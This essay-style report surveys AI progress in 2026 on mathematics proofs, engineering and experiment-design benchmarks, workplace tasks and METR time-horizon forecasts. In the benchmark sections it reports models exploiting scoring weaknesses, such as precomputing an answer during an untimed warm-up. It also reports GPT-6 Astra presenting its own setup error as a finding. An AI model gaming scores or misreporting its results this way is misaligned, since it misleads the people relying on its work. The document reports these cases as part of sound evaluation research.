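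However, problems labeled "open" have sometimes already been solved. A website tracks the many problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. A system that finds a forgotten solution has searched the literature well, but it has not overcome a novel obstacle. Famous problems are unlikely to have forgotten solutions, because specialists would know about them.

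Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one, but that is usually a much smaller job. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a theorem about prime numbers that has a 199-page paper but only a nine-line formal statement.

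The same features make mathematics a poor test of diversity. A proof needs no instruments, materials or suppliers, and a failed attempt doesn't ruin a sample or offend a colleague. The task fits on a page and doesn't change while the system works on it. Mathematics involves many different skills, but one problem rarely needs more than a few. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap only hints that mathematical skill doesn't carry over to everything else.

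### The record of 2026 and its selection

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to problems in fields from group theory to cryptography. An internal version of Astra had found them using about $2,000 of computation, and people then used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. A few days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he argued, their speed would have led to many more results.

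Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. According to Leech and colleagues, the release offers full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solves special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or just under 6% of the problems tried. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt had produced almost all the results.

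The success rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 partly addresses his objection, but an overall rate doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The change from 45% to 9% reflects the choice of problems and the effort spent on them as much as it reflects the model.

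*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) describes how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. In mid-2025, the headline news was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best high-school students. By djbinder's account, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, then solved dozens of open problems over a few months in 2026. These included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved in November with internal Claude models.

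Famous problems of this kind have decades of partial results and failed approaches behind them, and a language model was probably trained on most of that work. Successes on these problems can't show whether an obscure problem would be harder for AI because there is less to build on, or easier because few people have tried it.

Results also differ in how novel they are. When OpenAI launched Astra, for example, it announced that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the best known figure from 246 to 240. The question was already well known, so judging how much of the answer was new requires the details of the method.

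### One result in detail

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps. A polynomial map uses addition and multiplication to turn several numbers, such as *x*, *y* and *z*, into the same number of new ones. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches small volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different points that are close enough together cannot land in the same place. The conjecture was that, for polynomial maps on complex numbers that meet this condition, no two different points could land in the same place, however far apart they were.

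With one variable, this is easy to prove. A polynomial whose slope is never zero has a constant slope, so its formula is *ax* + *b*, which never gives the same value twice. In July 2026, Alpöge announced that the conjecture fails with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map is

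$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school arithmetic. At the second point, for instance, the bottom line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. According to Fortune (2026), the result had been verified by the next morning.

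Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, analysed the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and considered it highly unlikely that anyone could find it by brute force. The map's highest-degree term has degree seven, so the determinant of a general map of this size is a polynomial of degree up to 18. All its coefficients except the constant must vanish, which imposes 1,329 conditions. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but its formula comes to 1,329.) The three polynomials that make up such a map have only 120 coefficients each, or 360 in total.

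The map looks much less miraculous once one knows where it could have come from. Take a linear expression *L* and a quadratic expression *Q*, and multiply them to get a cubic. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which *L* and *Q* produced it, because any of its three linear factors could have been *L*. The three points above correspond to three ways of splitting one cubic:

$$u^2v - \tfrac{1}{4}v^3 = v\left(u - \tfrac{1}{2}v\right)\left(u + \tfrac{1}{2}v\right)$$

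The linear factor is *v* at the first point, *u* − *v*/2 at the second, and *u* + *v*/2 at the third, up to a change of sign. Multiplication therefore maps three different pairs to the same product, as a counterexample requires.

Nearby pairs, however, stay distinct. If *L* and *Q* have no root in common, a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to *L*. The resultant of *L* and *Q* is zero exactly when they share a root. Fixing it at 1 keeps their roots apart and also rules out doubling *L* and halving *Q*, which would leave the product unchanged.

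*L* has two coefficients and *Q* has three, so the pairs form a five-dimensional space, which the condition on the resultant cuts to four dimensions. Another obstacle is that this four-dimensional space is too curved to serve as the starting space for an ordinary polynomial map. Fixing a particular coefficient of the cubic at 1 leaves a three-dimensional slice, which polynomial formulas can straighten into ordinary space. Tao proves this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. This straightening works for only one of the three possible types of slice.

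Almost all the techniques used here are old. Mathematicians have long known how to multiply polynomials, compute resultants and track roots. The new part was using these techniques, with the right slice, to answer a question about polynomial maps that had been open for 87 years.

But people worked out the explanation after Fable had produced the map, in order to understand the result, so it doesn't establish how Fable arrived at the formula. Fable may have started from factorisation, or searched among maps with certain symmetries and found one that worked.

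### Recombination, search or new ideas

These proofs considerably support the objection that new problems only recombine known skills. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded to the October release, recognised one of his favourite tricks, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The model had used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions deeply creative. His remark that human mathematicians also have only a few tricks means that reusing known techniques doesn't distinguish AI mathematics from the human kind.

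In another case, from fluid dynamics, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge announced in September that a solution of the equations for an ideal fluid can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Guillen takes this as support for viewing language models as a cultural technology that draws on the work of a whole community. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, similarly thinks a key factor is that the models have absorbed the entire past literature, which no person can do.

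Even very important results can contain little that is new. The 199-page paper from October concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1, though under the Riemann hypothesis all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues tentatively cite the verdict "nothing much" on its originality. The paper also contains a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, so it may do more than recombine existing methods.

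Another possible explanation for the results is wide search. When candidates are quick to check, a system can produce many, discard the failures and publish the rest. If this explains the results, AI should be especially good at finding counterexamples, since a single object settles the question and a program can often test it in seconds. Counterexamples made up only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release, which gives this prediction little support. Gowers had already pointed out in August that language models could also find proofs of difficult statements.

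The amount of text that the model produced also limits how many approaches it could have tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that an average result took between one million and 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. If a serious attempt at a proof takes 100,000 tokens, the model could have made between 10 and 200 attempts per result. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a few hundred attempts cannot cover them, and the model must have been good at choosing promising approaches. This estimate doesn't apply to the paper on the zeta function, which OpenAI did not produce with its standard procedure. It also excludes the attempts that the model made during training, when it may have learned to choose approaches by trial and error.

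The argument that the systems form new ideas relies mostly on expert judgement. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of the "clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". He wrote this within days of the release, before anyone could have studied all the papers. People also disagree on how unusual a combination must be to count as a new idea.

Better evidence would come from changing a model's training data or removing its means of checking its work. Developers could train a model without the papers that contain a key method, such as Sauer's trick, and then give it the problems that the original model solved using that method. If the new model failed, the original success probably depended on recombination. If it reinvented the method, or found another of comparable depth, it would have formed an idea that its training did not supply. Removing the proof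 checker and other tests would show how much the model relies on search, since a system that works by discarding failed attempts should do much worse when it cannot identify them.

Full records of the work, including failed attempts, would also help. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, together with summaries of the model's attempts. Prompts matter because they can contain part of the solution. Goldberg's example of a prompt that now solves some real problems begins, "Solve problem X, perhaps building on Y and Z". If a person chose Y and Z, the model only had to work out how to combine them.

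On present evidence, recombining known methods with good judgement explains most of these results, and blind search explains few of them. This is enough to support the argument about novel obstacles, because a system that applied its old strategies unchanged would not have solved these problems. It had to work out something new to it, even if every component had already been published. The Jacobian counterexample would score at least a 2 on the scale used for the plant pots, because it required a new combination of methods. A 3 would require evidence that no method the system knew would have worked.

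### Choosing questions and building theories

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. Famous problems served as landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it could appear in a textbook. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage the field by leaving no time for this work.

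A problem can aid understanding even when nobody solves it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers, also a medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but found a pattern in the gaps between powers. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 7, 19 and 37 apart, those gaps differ by 12 and 18, and these differ by 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Other powers follow the same pattern. He would not have discovered this if a machine had simply confirmed the theorem for him.

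The medallists' argument also affects how much we can infer about a system from a problem it solves. The link between solving a landmark problem and having new insight comes from observing people, who cannot read the whole literature or make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. This link may be weaker for machines. The number of solved problems is still good evidence that AI can overcome obstacles nobody had overcome before, but it is less direct evidence that the AI has developed ideas of wider use.

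Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. This reasonably answers the worry that AI proofs are too hard to follow, but it leaves the interpretation to people, so it doesn't show that AI can interpret proofs itself.

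In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. They therefore can't simply request the theorems they need, because they won't know which ones to request. If Cohn is right, choosing questions is a separate obstacle in research, and a system could be excellent at proofs without being able to overcome it.

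The record of 2026 hardly tests this ability. People drew up OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems, and Mathew prompted the question about the Jacobian conjecture. But long proofs do require a system to choose intermediate questions. One of the October papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release. The obvious proof required defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a way that mathematicians had been unable to do, and the model's proof avoids this step. Finding a way around it meant asking a better question, although people still set the final goal.

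Theory building is even harder to assess. A theory supplies definitions that make later problems easier, as the theory of limits did for integration. Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians know much of the hard work is making sense of existing results, not proving theorems. Some of the October papers already build on others, and four cite the theorem about the zeta function, but using a theorem is different from adopting a new concept because it makes a subject clearer.

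Mathematicians also come up with ideas for theorems and reorganise results to make them clear. AI is still bad at some of this work, and one mathematician's experience suggests that these tasks take up a lot of time. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can do some tasks in minutes that used to take hours. A 50% gain means that AI has removed only a third of the original working time. This is one person's estimate, and dynomight expects a workflow designed around AI to be much faster.

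The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences believes that people will remain essential for finding promising questions and supplying key ideas, according to a summary that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*. The claim about key ideas is already doubtful, since most of the October results needed only a single prompt. There is less evidence about whether people will remain essential for finding questions. To test this, researchers could train a system on mathematics published before a certain date, ask it for definitions and conjectures, and have experts compare these blind with what people proposed at the time. The experts could judge immediately whether a conjecture was interesting, but it might take decades of further work to find out whether it was worth making.

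## Long research work as a test of diversity

A research project usually requires many more kinds of skill than a proof does. In 2026, several teams gave AI agents longer assignments in which one agent had to plan the work, build something, test it, interpret the results and recover from setbacks. On a test of experimental design, the best model needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts, but on ordinary assignments at a research organisation, no model's work met the standard for employees.

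### Failures at different stages of a project

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven leading models on 36 engineering projects. Each project begins with a program or AI model that works but performs poorly, and the agent has two to twelve hours to improve it. Fifteen projects involve optimising computer systems, ten are puzzles and challenges, seven involve developing AI models, and four use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. A checking program then scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

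Every model attempted every project three times with the same harness, for a total of 756 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 in average score, but only 0.122 when counting just each model's best attempt at each project. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but did so less reliably than the stronger ones. The runs took place between June and 10 July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

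A final score does not show at which stage an agent did badly, so the researchers calculated three more scores from the records of each run. The solution framing score is higher when an agent reaches good results early. If two agents both finish at 0.6, the one that got there in the first hour scores higher than the one that got there in the last. The execution score depends on how many of the agent's saved versions run and give correct results, with a deduction for coding errors. The feedback control score compares the final result with the best one the agent reached during the run. If a change made the result worse, this score also depends on how fully and how quickly the agent recovered.

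Fixed formulas, not an AI judge, produce all three scores. But the framing score depends only on results, so an agent with a good idea and faulty code would do badly on it.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same average final score and the same framing score, but they had trouble in different places.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
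| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored versions per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Versions preceded by a coding error | 0.8% | 17.6% |
| Share of the best result present in the first version | 45.3% | 83.7% |
| How often a change made the result worse | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Credit for recovering from such changes | 61.4% | 32.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ran into coding errors far more often, while GPT-5.5 more often made changes that worsened its result. Gemini's higher score for feedback control is partly misleading because it produced only two or three versions per run, which gave it few chances to make its result worse. When it did make its result worse, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Most of Gemini's success came from a good first version, and it improved on that only a little, whereas GPT-5.5 started lower and kept improving.

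The weakest stage also depended on the kind of project. Averaged over the seven models, the CUDA projects had the lowest scores for framing (0.370) and execution (0.850), but a high score for feedback control (0.924). The agents struggled to speed up these programs, but seldom lost an improvement once they had it. When developing AI models, they almost always produced something that ran (0.985 for execution), but had the most trouble keeping their gains (0.743 for feedback control). This fits the argument that removing one bottleneck soon exposes another, since an agent with perfect execution would still have been held back by different weaknesses in different projects.

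The researchers also examined how much agents learned during a project. About halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with only the current version of its work, without its memory, notes or code comments. For six of the seven models, the next version scored 0.04 to 0.15 points lower than the one an agent with its memory intact produced. Notes and memory therefore contribute to results on real engineering work, as they do in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

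Lessons from one project were less dependable in the next. Each model wrote down what it had learned from a finished project, then used this advice on a different project of the same general kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose by 0.093, partly because its advice to check its work and restore earlier versions ended complete failures, which had made up 13 of its 57 earlier runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell slightly. On one project, Opus 4.7 spent six rounds on an old strategy of storing answers for reuse without checking whether the new inputs repeated, which they hardly ever did.

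In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign that models improved when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game.

### Designing experiments without writing the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures what it calls experimental research taste, the ability to design useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It tests this ability separately from programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia processor for AI work) and reports the results. The model then reads the report and proposes the next experiment. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.

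The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small language model trained on this text should predict good writing in all nine languages, which count equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A first experiment might give every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. Later experiments might remove menus and spam, or test whether so much repetition helps.

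In outline, a model's score is its compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\text{processor hours the expert needed}}{\text{processor hours the model needed}}$$

where both figures are for reaching the same result. If an expert finishes the 40 hours with a certain result and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model uses all 40 hours to reach a result that the expert passed after ten, it is 0.25.

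The experts were 24 people with research experience related to their tasks, including former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, with the same coding agent and no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Against the best human attempt at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

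The interval is wide mainly because results varied so much between tasks. A model's multipliers on two tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more, even though both tasks came from AI research. Opus 5.5 may therefore not have been ahead of the experts on every task, despite its average of 2.3, and a project that needed several of these kinds of research could still expose a weakness.

The fixed coding agent wrote and debugged the code and ran the experiments, so a model's programming ability did not affect its result. A second AI system checked every description before the coding agent saw it, so that the model could not leave research decisions to the coding agent. The test therefore measured how well the model planned experiments, interpreted results and decided what to try next.

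Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this separation affected the scores by having Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it designed experiments for a separate copy of itself, a difference that chance could easily explain. Programming apparently did not limit Opus 4.8 on these tasks. The result might be different for a model that programs less well, or for programs much larger than one processor can run.

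The tasks leave out other parts of research as well. People had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success, and the scores came back within minutes. To test how much it matters that the measure of success is given, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to guess what the score would reward and build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the scoring method when they did these tasks.

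The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the expert began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied. If repeats differ by 0.02, an improvement of 0.01 may be luck, and these experts ignored single improvements of that size. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. People usually changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result.

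In a related test, Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments, given the earlier experiments in each run. On their measure, always predicting a repeat of the last score gives an error of 0.608, and chance variation makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models' errors were roughly halfway between the two. A researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't need to run the experiment, so better predictions would save processor time.

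### How often agents found new methods

Neither of these studies found much new methodology. Li and colleagues took the best of each model's three attempts at each project, which gave 252 solutions. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the solutions into eight categories with a fixed rubric. In the largest category, 111 solutions added several known techniques to a standard approach. The researchers checked every solution that Claude had labeled novel and kept the label for three.

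That check could remove solutions wrongly labelled novel, but it could not recover novel ones that the judge had put in another category, so the true number may be higher than three. All three used familiar components in an unexpected way. For example, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next image in a sequence by estimating how the parts of the picture were moving. None of the three came from the two models with the best results, though so few cases are weak evidence about which models are most inventive.

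Shortcuts were more common than new ideas. Sixteen of the 252 solutions exploited a weakness in the scoring, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of them. In one case from the experiment on transferring lessons, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up the calculation of a digital fingerprint for a file. Its program calculated the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run, so its score rose sharply although the calculation was no faster.

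In TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and labelled 540 solutions from 18 models. A solution was "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined published components, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one component, and "invented" if it contained a component that did not exist in the literature. Claude Fable 5.0 found no invented solutions among the 540 or among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Modified solutions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol and became more common in later models.

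The human experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The experts invented nothing either, so the absence of invention by AI is weak evidence of a gap between AI and people. A well-defined problem may not require a new method, or 40 hours of processor time may not be enough to find one. But because nothing was invented, success on TasteVal shows little about the most novel obstacles in research. The year's results in mathematics are better evidence about those obstacles.

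These tests are also limited in diversity. Both involve only computing. Epoch AI's first attempt to list the work involved in AI research included more than sixty tasks in six categories. Neither test requires the agent to deal with a supplier, prepare a sample or repair an instrument, so an agent could do well on both and still be unable to run a laboratory experiment.

### Assignments from a workplace

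Epoch AI has used its own work as a more varied test. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of the job to AI, which failed every task. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger test that used the standards Epoch applies to its staff. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models each received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

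Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, with work that satisfied an average of 65% of the items on Epoch's checklist. Epoch would be willing to automate a task at 100%, and it would have rejected or sent back the work on all 11 tasks.

When work is acceptable only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, a model can satisfy most items and still rarely produce acceptable work. If a task has ten independent items and a model satisfies each one 65% of the time, it will get all ten right in about 1% of attempts. To pass half the time, it would have to satisfy each item about 93% of the time. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the true pass rate is probably higher than 1%, but a model that satisfies 65% of items could still be far from automating the task. Hong and colleagues add that the 65% may consist mostly of the easier items.

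In their examples, the models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup mistake had caused them.

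In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a chart with too much information, while one of Epoch's designers produced a simple one. The models did better at programming and data analysis, where the assignment was clearer.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models (Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others), but none met the standard for employees. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) similarly concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development, based on early results from a separate test, InnovationEval.

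### Explanations for the weak results

One possible reason for the contrast between TasteVal and Epoch's results is that Epoch's grading is stricter.

| Study | What the agent had to do | Standard | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Improve a program or AI model | Score between 0 and 1, based on a starting version and an expert's solution | 0.739 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design and interpret experiments | Best human attempt at each task | 2.3 times as efficient |
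| Hong and colleagues | Complete an office assignment | Everything Epoch expects from an employee | 65% of requirements |

TasteVal counts only the final score, so a model can beat the experts there with muddled notes and an unreadable chart. Epoch would count either against it. An MIT study of general work tasks, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, shows how much results depend on the standard. AI models of late 2025 did at least minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of producing work of "superior" quality never exceeded 50%, however long they had.

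Two features of Epoch's test also keep its scores down. The models had only one attempt and no comments from a colleague, while a new employee's first draft often needs revision. A fairer comparison would give employees the same tasks under the same conditions. Epoch also removed a chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Dropping tasks once AI can do them makes AI look less capable than it is across the whole job.

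Strict grading is only part of the explanation. Astra presented a faulty setup as a discovery, and any research organisation would reject a report that did so, even under a lenient standard.

Missing context explains some failures better than others. An experienced employee knows things that nobody has written down, such as which charts readers misunderstood last year. Scores fell when Jaffe and Sherburn hid their scoring method, which suggests that models do worse when they have to work out for themselves what counts as success. But more background material would probably not have prevented the failures of Fable 5.1 and Astra. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples when it designed its crowded chart, and Astra's own records showed that more than a fifth of the runs had produced nothing.

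Unreliable execution was a problem for the models of early summer. In Li and colleagues' study, changing the harness for Kimi-K2.7-Code raised its average score by up to 0.055 but hardly changed its best results. Its weaker runs had therefore failed partly for reasons unrelated to its ability to find a solution. Running an agent several times and keeping the best result helps when the result is a program whose speed is easy to measure, but to choose the best research report, someone has to read every version.

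The length of a task alone seems to matter less than it did. Slay the Spire is a card game that requires a long series of decisions. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra, clicking on the screen without help, won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty level. At the hardest level it won only 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players, so it still handles some of the game's obstacles badly. But its record at the basic level shows that many steps alone do not make it fail. The game uses one set of rules throughout, whereas Epoch's assignments switch between gathering information, analysis, writing and design.

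The remaining explanation, missing skills, fits the described failures best. Astra's misreading of its own results resembles Fable 5.1's failure in TasteVal to check whether improvements were due to chance. Both models could run an experiment and calculate the outcome, but they were poor at identifying what else could have produced it. This step takes little of a project's time but determines whether the rest of the work has any value, so it is a good example of a weakness that other strengths cannot make up for. The evidence is still thin, because it consists of a few published examples and a review of some transcripts, with no count of how often each kind of mistake occurred.

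Choosing what to study may be another weak skill, which TasteVal does not measure. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. But such choices are hard to grade. Anthropic built a test from 92 comparisons between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Although the company looked for cases on which experienced researchers agree, it estimates that their choices would match the test's answers only about 77% of the time.

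A model may also have a skill that it doesn't use without prompting. In one version of TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model then began to write down numerical predictions before seeing the results and to list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Careful experimenters do both, and the model hadn't been trained to do either for this test. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. If larger tests confirm the gain, developers could correct part of the weakness in interpreting results with a different harness and more computation, without training a new model.

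## How novelty and diversity enter forecasts of AI progress

In the autumn of 2026, an AI model designed experiments more efficiently than experts, but no model did office assignments well enough to meet Epoch AI's standard. Anyone predicting when AI will automate research has to decide which kind of result to extrapolate. The usual method is to fit a trend to test scores, choose the score at which AI could do a research team's work, and find the date when the trend reaches it. This method assumes that progress on the test carries over to the work.

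That assumption can fail if a test's problems are less novel or less diverse than research problems. If they are less novel, developers can raise scores by training on similar material, without making a system much better at obstacles nobody has prepared it for. If they are less diverse, a system can score almost perfectly while lacking a skill that most projects need, and the date when it can do the work then depends on when it acquires that skill. For example, scores rose rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new but all used the same few controls.

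### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which rates a task by how long it takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) calculated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

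Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero, so a model has an even chance on a task exactly as long as its horizon. If β is 0.6 and the logarithms are base 2, the chance is 23% on a task four times as long as the horizon and 77% on one a quarter as long. It reaches 80% on tasks about a fifth as long as the horizon, which is close to the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

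GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. By 2026 the tasks were too short to measure the best models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

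In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with new tasks that include much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, with a central estimate of mid-2029. With the new figures, the estimate is the summer of 2027, about two years earlier. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months at the current rate.

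### What the trend leaves uncertain

The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The task lengths are estimates, some from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

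This check covers errors in timing the tasks but not the choice of tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Both sets consisted mainly of software work, so a set that more closely resembled a research project could change the estimate further.

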